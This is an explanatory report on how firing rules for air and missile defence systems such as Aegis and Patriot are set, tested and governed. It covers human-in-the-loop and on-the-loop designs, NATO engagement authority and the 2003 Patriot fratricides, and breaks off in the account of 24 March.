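# Automated firing decisions in air and missile defence: how the rules are set, tested and governed

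## How a missile-defence network decides to fire

Air and missile defence detects aircraft, drones, missiles, rockets and shells heading for a target and tries to destroy them before they arrive. Sensors, mostly radars, find objects in the air. The weapons used to stop them are usually guided missiles called interceptors, though guns and lasers can work at short range. A command network connects the sensors to the weapons, and its battle management software combines the sensor data, ranks threats and assigns interceptors to them. Attacking a particular target, by firing at it or by other means, is called an engagement.

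Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, trace how software came to be used in firing decisions. Gun crews once put up a curtain of shells and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between batteries. From the mid-1950s the main threat was the long-range bomber, and the new weapon was an expensive missile. Commanders wanted the best-placed battery to fire one missile at each bomber, or two at most, while friendly fighters flew in the same sky. Computers gradually took over that allocation. The Army's Missile Minder system recommended which battery should take which threat, and Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, had decision logic inside the weapon system itself. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes IBCS, a newer Army network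 that links sensors and launchers that used to work only within their own systems.

The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) and the U.S. Army's air-defence field manual (2020) publicly describe the procedure. Some of the wording may have changed since. A new joint edition appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, and the U.S. Army (2025) has reissued its manual.

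### From detection to result

The Army divides the sequence into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. Machines do nearly all of the first two. People choose where to put the radar and which sector it should cover, then the radar sweeps the sky and its software picks returns out of the noise. A return is only a hint that something is there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that software or an operator has to evaluate it before it becomes a track, which is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed, course and presumed identity. Every later step relies on the track, so a mistake in it affects them all. If the software merges two aircraft into one track, for example, everyone working on the later steps sees only one object.

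The network then classifies the object, for example as a cruise missile or a helicopter. At the same time, it separates real threats from decoys and debris, a step called discrimination. Software does most of this using the object's speed, height, flight path and radar signature, and an operator can correct the label if there is time.

Identifying the object as friendly or hostile is harder. Positive identification uses evidence from the object itself. Someone sees it, sensors recognise its emissions, or it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Procedural identification uses behaviour. Planners assign friendly aircraft routes, heights and times, and operators presume that an aircraft keeping to them is friendly and may presume that one breaking them is not. Both methods can mislead. An aircraft that does not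 answer an IFF query may be civilian or have a failed transponder, yet the U.S. Army lists a missing friendly code among the grounds on which a commander may declare an aircraft hostile.

Some systems can assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say this saves work and time when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can also lead to firing on friendly forces or civilians, or accidentally protecting the enemy. They give a similar warning about "formation assessment", in which operators apply one aircraft's identity to others flying with it.

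The software ranks threats mostly by arithmetic, projecting each track forward to estimate what it will hit and when. Commanders decide beforehand how much each asset is worth defending. They list the assets in order of priority, based on how much each matters to the operation, how easily it would recover from damage and how likely the enemy is to attack it. There are usually more assets on the list than the available defences can cover.

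Weapon assignment then pairs each threat with a launcher and, where the interceptor needs guidance in flight, with a radar. An operator can do this by eye for two threats, but ten threats and ten interceptors can be paired one-to-one in more than 3.6 million ways, and each interceptor fired at one missile is unavailable for the next. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, consider this the neglected part of the problem. A laser, for instance, must stay on one target for seconds and can't engage another during that time, so the order in which it takes its targets matters as much as its power. They work in the defence industry and want the government to buy software for these decisions, but the point about the laser doesn't depend on that interest.

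Someone must then approve the shot, unless it was approved in advance. People can do much less after launch. A "cease fire" order stops further firing at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire", the emergency order, requires the crew to stop those missiles from intercepting if that is technically possible. It may not be possible with a weapon like the shoulder-fired Stinger, which guides itself once launched. Finally, the software, the operator or both assess whether the target is gone and whether to fire again.

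### What people settle in advance

People exercise much of their judgment in this sequence hours or months before the engagement, when they set the engagement parameters. These are the conditions that determine what a defence system may fire at, where, when and with whose consent, and they come in seven kinds.

| Kind of parameter | What it settles | Example from American doctrine |
| --- | --- | --- |
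| Target type | Which classes of object a rule covers | One rule for ballistic missiles, another for aircraft |
| Speed and course | How the object must be moving | A ballistic trajectory; an aircraft in an attack posture |
| Area | Where the weapon may engage | A missile engagement zone; a sector with left and right limits |
| Time window | When the rule applies | A firing status that a commander declares for a stated period |
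| Identity evidence | How much proof of hostility the rule demands | Visual recognition; departure from an assigned route |
| Number of shots | How many interceptors to fire, and in what order | Two at once; one, then a look, then another |
| Required consent | Who must approve, if anyone | A sector commander for aircraft, the battery for ballistic missiles |

A track normally has to meet every condition, so a commander can loosen one and tighten another to compensate. For example, letting the system fire without human approval each time is less dangerous if it may fire only at fast objects coming straight in over a small area of sea.

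The number of shots is the one parameter with simple mathematics behind it. Suppose an interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target (an invented figure). One shot lets 30 per cent of threats through. Two independent shots let through 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, which would meet the U.S. Army's example goal of less than 10 per cent leakage. The crew can fire both interceptors almost together, called a salvo, or use shoot-look-shoot, in which they fire the second only if the first misses. A salvo always uses two interceptors, while shoot-look-shoot gives the same protection with an average of 1.3 but requires time to check the result of the first shot. These figures hold only if the two shots fail for unrelated reasons; if both interceptors are chasing a decoy, the second adds no protection.

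### Weapons free, tight and hold

The parameters are subordinate to the rules of engagement, which are orders stating when and against whom a force may use its weapons. In American practice, the joint force commander approves these rules for a theatre with advice from military lawyers, and allies may add their own national restrictions. The rules for air defence include the criteria for calling a track hostile and the weapons control status, a short instruction that can change by the hour.

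Under weapons hold, the most restrictive status, units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a higher authority. Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under weapons free, they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

The practical difference between tight and free is in how units treat an unidentified aircraft. Under tight, they may not attack it until evidence indicates that it is hostile, while under free they may attack it unless evidence indicates that it is friendly. A commander can order different statuses at the same time for different weapons, for different blocks of airspace, and for aircraft and ballistic missiles. No status removes the right of self-defence, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff add that a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally engage it whether friend or foe launched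 it.

### Who may authorise fire

The joint force commander holds the authority to engage and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander, usually the senior air officer. That commander may delegate it to regional and sector commanders, who may pass it on to battalions, batteries or single teams. One commander can hold identification authority, the right to label a track, while another holds engagement authority. Between these is commit authority, which allows a commander to prepare to engage, for example by sending a fighter towards the object, but not to fire. A senior commander may delegate identification and commit authority but keep engagement authority, to prevent a junior headquarters from accidentally escalating a conflict.

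The level of command at which a firing decision can be made depends mostly on the target. In the scheme of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range units at the lowest level may decide on cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide on ballistic missiles, but decisions on enemy aircraft normally stay at sector level or higher. Aircraft are slower, they carry people, and friends and enemies may fly the same model. Release authority originates with the President for the ground-based interceptors that protect the American homeland against long-range ballistic missiles.

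Doctrine also distinguishes three modes of control. In centralised control, the battery asks permission to engage each target. In decentralised control, it fires under standing rules while a higher headquarters watches and intervenes only in exceptional cases. In "autonomous operations", a term that does not refer to software, the battery has lost all contact with its headquarters and its commander decides alone. Some units operate almost entirely outside the near-real-time chain of approvals. The U.S. Army delegates fire against rockets, mortars and small drones to the lowest level that the rules permit, because those engagements cannot wait for approval from higher headquarters.

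A defence can stay idle if nobody has delegated the authority to act in advance. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

### An illustrative time budget

Why so much has to be settled in advance becomes clearer with a low-flying missile and a ship's radar. Radar works roughly in straight lines, and the Earth curves away beneath them. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the distance to the horizon is about √(2Rh). The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, about 8,500 km. With heights in metres and distance in kilometres, the horizon then lies 4.12√h away. The missile has a horizon too, so the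 two distances add:

distance ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying 5 m above it, the radar horizon is about 28 km (4.12 × (√20 + √5)). The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 m/s.

Only part of this time is available for deciding whether to fire. If, purely for illustration, the system needs ten seconds to build a firm track and identify it, and the interceptor flies for ten seconds, the defender has 72 seconds to decide about the slow missile and 11 to decide about the fast one. Firing a second interceptor only after the first has missed adds roughly another ten seconds of flight. There is time for this against the slow missile. Against the fast one, it leaves about a second for the decision, before any allowance for judging whether the first shot worked, so the defender will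 probably fire a salvo. If six fast missiles arrive together, a person who must approve each shot separately has less than two seconds for each.

Placing the radar higher gives more warning. A powerful enough radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m could detect the same missile from about 235 km, which gives 13 minutes against the slow missile and more than four against the fast one. This extra time is a large part of the case for networks in which one unit fires on data from another's sensor. It is also a reason to be wary of any general claim that people are too slow for missile defence, since whether they are depends on the speed and number of the missiles and where the radar is.

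### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers classify firing designs by the human operator's role. A system with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves the engagement, while a system with a human on the loop fires by itself as a person watches and can stop it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Pentagon's closest terms for these are semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems.

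The two designs are adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting on it. The displays, the software and the seconds available may be identical, but an operator who does nothing prevents a shot at level five and allows one at level six.

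Whether an operator must approve each target or only supervise is often a matter of policy rather than hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone that the American company Anduril has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator "on the loop", or supervising. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Air defence crews can change the arrangement during a battle. In Patriot's automatic mode, for example, the system fires at any track that meets its parameters unless an operator intervenes, and the order "engage hold" blocks automatic fire at one chosen target.

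Whether in-the-loop designs are safer depends on what the person can contribute in the time available, and the research that Hawley and colleagues review is discouraging. Even motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. People who rely on automated decisions attend less to evidence that contradicts those decisions, a tendency known as automation bias. An operator who has not been actively involved is slow to notice when something abnormal happens and slow to resume an active role. The more dependable the automation has been, the more harm its rare failures do. Much of this evidence comes from aviation, power plants and factories, and the review includes no measurements of air-defence crews, so it is stronger evidence that these problems would affect such crews than of how severe they would be.

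A missile-defence operator is supposed to check the system's judgment, but the track, label and recommendation on the screen all come from that same system. With only eleven seconds and no other source of information, the operator's most reasonable choice is usually to agree. But an operator who always agrees delays the engagement without preventing any errors.

Requiring an operator's consent is more useful when the operator has something the software lacks, such as a radio call about an aircraft returning late, a view out of the window, or time to ask a nearby ship what is on its screens. Hawley and colleagues argue more generally that people add most in ambiguous, unpredictable situations and very little where designers can specify the task completely. Consent also matters for accountability. The U.S. Army insists that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility, and an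 inquiry can start with the named person who approved the engagement. This is a reason to keep consent even where it prevents few mistakes, though it puts the operator in a hard position.

### Two kinds of error

An unintended engagement occurs when a defence fires at a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. It is called fratricide when the victim belongs to one's own or an allied force. A threat that gets through the defence is called a leaker.

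Changing a rule to prevent mistaken firing on harmless tracks usually lets more attackers through, and vice versa, because friendly and hostile tracks can look alike. A damaged friendly aircraft may approach fast, off its route and without answering IFF, and an attacker may fly slowly down a civilian corridor. In an invented example, a network detects 1,000 harmless tracks and 10 hostile ones in a day. A loose rule that catches every attacker but misidentifies 1 per cent of the harmless tracks selects 20 targets. Half of them are harmless, despite the low error rate, because harmless tracks far outnumber hostile ones. A stricter rule that misidentifies only 0.1 per cent of the harmless tracks might catch eight of the ten attackers. It would spare nine of the harmless tracks that the loose rule selected but let two attackers through.

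Where to set the rule depends on how much harm each error would do. If W is the harm of a wrongful shot and L the harm of a leaker (a hostile track that gets through), firing does less expected harm than waiting once the probability that the track is hostile exceeds W/(W + L). The threshold is 90 per cent when a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a leaker, and 10 per cent when a leaker is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot. No commander works this out at the console, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reason the same way. They write that defending against many simultaneous aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, may require accepting weaker identification and more risk to friends to keep a leaker from reaching its target, and they leave that choice to the commander.

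The trade-off is less severe where the overlap is small. Ballistic missiles follow a path that no airliner flies, so the U.S. Army bases its rules for them on trajectory and generally treats them as hostile. The overlap is much larger for small drones. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant classify this as a failure to tell one object from another.

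The main way to reduce both errors at once is to gather better evidence by using another sensor, taking a second look or querying a neighbouring unit. Each of these takes time, and a missile travelling at 900 m/s gets 9 km closer every ten seconds.

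## Aegis: firing rules written as if-then statements

Someone has to write engagement parameters in a form a computer can apply. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is a good example because the Navy has let an outsider watch its crews operate it. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a single automated system that handles a target "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets at once. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, says Aegis was first fielded in 1983 and that more than eighty warships carry it.

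The problem it was meant to solve was lack of time. In 1981 Phillips, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advises the Navy on its combat systems, gave the example of a missile flying at three times the speed of sound. It covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. In that time a group of ships has to recognise it as hostile, decide which of them will fire, and choose a weapon.

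### What a doctrine statement contains

For Aegis crews, "doctrine" has a narrower meaning than it does in military manuals. It refers to the rules in the ship's computer that determine how the combat system responds to sensor data (Bath, 2020, *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*). Each rule, called a doctrine statement, pairs conditions on a track with an action. If the track meets the conditions, the computer carries out the action.

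*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper by a serving commander, quotes a 1987 article by John Gersh on the kinds of condition a statement can test. These are the track's position, its movement, how close it will pass, its identity, its response to an IFF query, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Operators enter the statements by hand at a console. According to a US military specification, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the purpose of this manual entry is to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

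The statements can also control actions other than firing. Some direct the radar to concentrate on a sector. Others, which Bath calls identification doctrine, set what further evidence the system needs before it labels a track. A firing statement may then treat that label as fact, so a wrong label can satisfy one of the conditions for firing.

Another limitation of the if-then form is that a simple doctrine statement contains no probability that a track is hostile. The people who write it therefore approximate the threshold for firing with cut-offs in speed, distance and course. If the rule starts at 250 m/s, a track at 249 m/s falls outside it, however suspicious it looks in other respects. Bath wrote in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine intelligence and background knowledge numerically with sensor data. A warning that an attack is likely therefore affects firing decisions mostly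 through people, who can respond by activating a stricter or looser set of statements. The advantage of if-then rules is that officers can read them, argue about them and test them before they sail.

### From manual fire to Auto-Special

Aegis has four settings for engagements. Scharre learned about them from Captain Pete Galluch, who then headed the Navy's Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia.

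| Setting | What the computer does | What a person must do before launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Shows the track and supports the crew's work | Select the target, work through each step and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Make the final decision to fire |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Take a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Completes the engagement, including the launch | Nothing, once the statement is active and the weapons are live |

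Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop. Only Auto-Special is automatic, with a human on the loop. That mode justifies the statement in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that Aegis can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot.

Each statement can have its own setting, so a ship can use several at once. A captain might require consent before firing at aircraft but allow automatic fire at cruise missiles, which give less warning. Crews also group statements into packages that they can activate with one button. They use non-saturation packages when they can examine each threat, and saturation packages when too many threats arrive at once for them to do so.

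Galluch thinks manual control works well against one or two missiles. He worries that when cruise missiles arrive from several directions, the ten or twelve people on watch may miss one because they are also directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats.

A formula that Bath gives for layered defence helps to show what delay costs. If each layer has a chance p of destroying a missile, there are L layers, and T missiles arrive, the chance of destroying all of them is:

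[1 − (1 − p)^L]^T

With five missiles and an invented p of 70 per cent, three layers stop the whole raid 87 per cent of the time, two layers 62 per cent and one layer 17 per cent. If waiting for consent uses up the time in which the outermost layer could have fired, the chance of stopping the whole raid drops from 87 to 62 per cent. As with a pair of interceptors, these figures hold only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, which Bath considers more likely when each layer uses a different technology.

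### Who writes the rules, and who can stop them

Months before a ship deploys, a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis starts to consider the expected missions, the intelligence and the region. It recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the western Pacific may need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ. Montgomery adds that crews should update their statements whenever the ship moves to another region.

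The crew then tests the statements, including how those in a package overlap. On arrival they test them again to check whether anything in the local environment would cause the ship to fire in peacetime. The Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch separate from the software, makes this safe. No voltage can reach the weapons unless someone has inserted the key and turned it from red to green. With the switch at red, the crew can see if the computer decides to fire at a passing aircraft, but no missile leaves the ship.

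Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, unless the captain delegates that authority in written orders to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. Activating doctrine statements takes seconds, and Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with none active, provided they were built, tested and ready.

Scharre concludes that Aegis automation captures the intentions of the captain who will use it, unlike systems whose designers fixed the rules years earlier. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that policy should define human judgment across the whole engagement process instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation. Aegis fits this argument because the ship's review board exercises much of that judgment. The weakness of this arrangement is that the board has to predict what will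 be in the sky, possibly months ahead.

Once the rules are active, the crew has three ways to stop a shot. They can deactivate the statement, but this also removes its protection against real attackers. They can turn the key back to red, which doesn't depend on the software being right but disables all the ship's weapons at once. After launch, they can order the missile to destroy itself. When Galluch's team demonstrated this on a simulator, the missile disappeared from the display a few seconds after they pressed the button, so the order must be given at least a few seconds before impact.

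The same demonstration gives a rough idea of each mode's speed. In manual mode, the team went from a new track to a launch in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the tactical action officer turning the key to green, and he turned it back to red immediately afterwards.

Scharre took this as evidence that the crew did not trust the automation and had kept control of it. That is right about the demonstration, but the team faced only one simulated track at a time. An officer who turns a key for each shot is in practice approving each shot, even in Auto-Special. In a saturation attack he would presumably have to leave the key on green, and only then would Auto-Special be automatic, as its name suggests. Someone would still be beside the switch. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre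 objects to the argument that Aegis has already settled the case for unsupervised weapons. He says the equivalent of using such a weapon would be to set a ship to Auto-Special, point it at enemy territory and have everybody get off.

### One statement, three tracks

An invented statement shows what the review board is up against. All its numbers are made up for the example.

- **If** the track's course will bring it within 3 km of the ship,
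- **and** its speed is between 250 and 1,000 m/s,
- **and** it is within 25 km of the ship,
- **and** it has given no friendly IFF reply,
- **then** fire.

Three objects approach a ship. A sea-skimming missile flies straight at it at 300 m/s. An airliner flies at 260 m/s along a civilian route that points at the ship for a while, then bends and passes 20 km to one side. The airliner has a civilian transponder but no friendly military code. A friendly jet is returning at 280 m/s to a carrier 2 km from the ship, and slows to 130 m/s as it gets near. Its transponder fails late in the approach.

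| Track and moment | Closing course | Speed band | Area | No friendly reply | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile, 25 km out | Met | Met | Met | Met | Fire |
| Airliner, 60 km out, before the bend | Met | Met | Not met | Met | No shot |
| Airliner, 20 km out, after the bend | Not met | Met | Met | Met | No shot |
| Jet, 20 km out, transponder working | Met | Met | Met | Not met | No shot |
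| Jet, 8 km out, slow, transponder silent | Met | Not met | Met | Met | No shot |

The statement gives the right answer every time, but at each of the four harmless moments only one condition prevents the shot, a different one each time. Loosening any of these four conditions would therefore cause a mistaken shot, even if the captain had a sensible reason for doing it.

If the captain extends the **area** to 75 km to gain more time, Aegis fires at the airliner before it reaches the bend. The change does not help against the missile, which stays below the ship's radar horizon until it is about 28 km away. The extra 47 km would add high-flying aircraft but almost no sea-skimmers.

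If the captain has to protect a tanker some distance away, the **course** condition may have to cover tracks that will pass within 25 km of the warship. That protects the tanker, but it also leads Aegis to fire at the airliner after the bend, when the aircraft threatens neither vessel.

Lowering the **speed** limit to 40 m/s would let the statement cover propeller-driven drones, but it would also cover the jet as it slows down to land with a silent transponder, and the result would be fratricide. A better way to deal with the drones is to write a separate statement for slow tracks and put it in Semi-Auto. A drone flying at 50 m/s needs more than eight minutes to cross 25 km, so there is time to ask a person.

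Finally, the crew may drop the **reply** condition because they suspect the enemy has copied the friendly code. The statement then applies to the returning jet while it is still 20 km out, even though it is answering every query correctly.

Aegis can also fire on the friendly jet without any loosening of the conditions. If the transponder fails a little earlier, while the jet is still inside 25 km and flying at 280 m/s, the jet meets all four conditions and Aegis fires, as the captain instructed. The conditions describe an attacker by its behaviour, and for those few seconds the friendly pilot is behaving like one. A crew using Auto SM might have heard the pilot report the fault by radio, but the if-then statement has no condition for a radio call.

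### Why crews hesitate to use the automatic mode

Operators Montgomery interviewed lacked confidence in the automatic mode, partly because they did not fully understand how doctrine statements interact. The invented example suggests why. If meeting any one active statement is enough to trigger fire, every statement added to a package gives a harmless aircraft another way to qualify as a target. A reviewer who checks the statements separately can find each one reasonable and still miss their combined effect.

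The operators' other reason was the radar, which can report objects that don't exist or miss real ones when the air is turbulent or a nearby coast creates clutter. A false track that meets a rule's conditions will trigger it. The error rate is classified. Montgomery infers that it is high enough to worry operators, which is plausible, but their unease could also come from long practice in peacetime, when a single wrongful shot could be a catastrophe and a fast reaction rarely matters. The operators also told her that the decision to use lethal force belongs to the commanding officer. Aegis crews have had particular reason to think so since 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

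Montgomery describes the result as a deliberate human break before engagement, which in practice turns a supervised automatic system into one that needs human consent to fire. She thinks this is dangerous. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The captain has configured Aegis to require permission before firing, and the firing key is off. When the alarm sounds, missiles travelling at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away. The ship's interceptors have only begun to climb when the missiles hit.

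She chose the timing in this illustrative story, and with so little warning, automatic fire might not have saved the ship either, because an interceptor needs time to reach its target. Her argument is more persuasive about which mode to choose beforehand. A captain in disputed waters has to choose between a peacetime and a wartime setting without knowing whether an attack is imminent, and the peacetime setting fails worst against the fastest attacks.

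In 2018 Scharre was impressed by the Navy's safety record, which he credited to active crews, tight control over firing and a culture preoccupied with accidents. By then Aegis ships had gone nearly thirty years without another disaster like the one in 1988. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after people ordered the engagement. Careful control of the automatic mode does not prevent every mistake on an Aegis ship, because people can also order fire on the wrong aircraft themselves.

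### The Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

Aegis crews had to use these rules in combat from October 2023, as the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, launched missiles and drones over the Red Sea. The U.S. Navy calls the destroyer USS Carney's fight on 19 October 2023 the most intense combat engagement by one of its warships since the Second World War. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, told Task & Purpose that there were 19 threats that day, while on other days there were none, or a launch that never reached the Red Sea. The Carney had 51 engagements with the Houthis during its seven-month deployment, according to USNI News' *Destroyer USS Carney Returns Home After Seven-Month Deployment, 51 Houthi Engagements*.

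These figures do not show which setting the Carney's crew used, so on their own they do not justify citing the ship's success as evidence for either automatic fire or human approval. Fifty-one engagements in seven months is fewer than two a week, and at that rate people could have approved every shot. The 19 threats in one day may have called for Auto-Special, depending on how many arrived together. A crew can deal by hand with 19 drones that come one after another over several hours, but may not manage five missiles in the same minute. Because settings can differ by type of target, the crew could also have required human approval for drones and allowed automatic fire at ballistic missiles on the same evening.

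Fabey's *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* reports that in May 2024 Robertson praised a network of technicians ashore who helped the crew adapt their use of Aegis during the deployment. That kind of help is quick because much of Aegis's behaviour depends on statements and settings that a crew can change on board. Changes to the underlying program take longer. The Navy makes the large ones in numbered versions called baselines, which come years apart. Bath describes a faster route for urgent needs between baselines, called Aegis Speed to Capability.

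Some of what the ships lacked may not have required new software. CIMSEC, an independent forum on naval affairs, published an argument that American ships entered the Red Sea fight without environmental data that affect the parameters of any air engagement. According to this argument, the Navy had finalised tools and procedures for this many years earlier, but they had not reached the fleet in time. If so, the operators who told Montgomery in 2019 that they were uneasy about radar in difficult atmospheric conditions had identified a real gap that better doctrine statements alone could not have closed.

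### The same system on land in Romania and Poland

Aegis Ashore puts a subset of a ship's Aegis components in a building, to intercept ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. NATO (2016) reported that the site at Deveselu in Romania became operational on 12 May 2016, and expected the one at Redzikowo in Poland to follow in about 2018. NATO announced that the Polish site was operational in July 2024. Its Allied Air Command has taken control of that site, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Missile defence*. The two sites are part of a wider network under an American plan for Europe. The plan's first phase has been running since the end of 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *The European Phased Adaptive Approach at a Glance*. The network also includes a radar in Turkey, a command centre at Ramstein in Germany and Aegis ships based in Spain.

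On a ship, one captain approves the rules, but a missile heading for Europe could concern all 32 members of NATO, and they wouldn't have time to discuss it after launch. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, the flight time for a missile on the most efficient path over a distance R is about √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For 2,500 km, that is 714 seconds, or just under 12 minutes. The Earth's curvature adds a little more than a minute. If the governments shared the 714 seconds equally, each would have 22 seconds to speak, even if detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight took no time.

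Governments that want such a defence to work therefore have to agree in advance on what it may fire at, and let a commander apply the agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* describes a similar US Navy principle of central planning and decentralised execution, which lets commanders react when there is very little time to engage. This supports the case for pre-agreed NATO rules but does not show what the allies' rules contain. NATO says that missile defences give civilian and military leaders more time in a crisis to choose a response. That is compatible with quick firing decisions, because if a commander can fire an interceptor under standing rules, governments have longer to consider whether to retaliate.

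Firing rules for ballistic missiles are also easier to agree on than most, because their trajectories distinguish them from aircraft. The harmless launches most likely to be mistaken for an attack are satellite launches and missile tests, which governments can announce beforehand. Rules for firing on aircraft are harder to agree on. Breaking Defense reported that NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, declined to say whether Poland could shoot down an intruding aircraft on its own authority or had to follow rules common to all 32 members.

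In 2026 the alliance reportedly went further in the Baltic states. According to Grosswald's newsletter article *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, authority to engage aircraft passed from national capitals to NATO's top military commander in Europe, which removed the minutes that consultation used to take. By the same account, if a pilot or a missile crew misidentified an aircraft over Vilnius, NATO's military command would now have to answer for it, rather than a national government.

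## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automatic mode and three attacks on friendly aircraft

Aegis crews have mostly kept their system's automatic mode in reserve, but the U.S. Army relied on Patriot's automatic mode during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Within eleven days, Patriot batteries had shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

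The batteries were in the region to stop short-range ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four coalition countries. The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. A battery fired under this exception in the first attack on a friendly aircraft.

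### 23 March: a Tornado with a silent transponder

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF board of inquiry, a Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria, the crew fired in self-defence, and the interceptor killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

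The Cove's *Lessons Learned*, an Australian Army article, treats this as an automatic system working within the parameters people had given it. The classification criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in service around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

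A friendly IFF reply would have prevented the shot. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's transponder before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for returning with a broken transponder, but they could use it only if they knew theirs was broken.

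The battery couldn't see the wider air picture and reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could send encrypted IFF queries, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted check that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, since a transponder without power presumably answers in neither mode.

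Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide whether to fire. The RAF board put it at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may cover different intervals. The three minutes include the interceptor's flight, and the figure of less than ten seconds may cover only the time left after the track had met every condition for firing. The board's figure is probably the best estimate of the time for the decision, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

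It is also unclear whether the crew or the system fired the missile. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but according to the British summary, the crew launched it. This difference matters less because the crew believed the label, so they would have approved the shot if asked and would not have stopped an automatic launch.

The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the crew's training and the route that planners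 had given the aircraft.

### 24 March: an F-16 fires on a Patriot radar

Coalition pilots had reason to be nervous about Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes an account by Lambeth of aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. They dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and frantically called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

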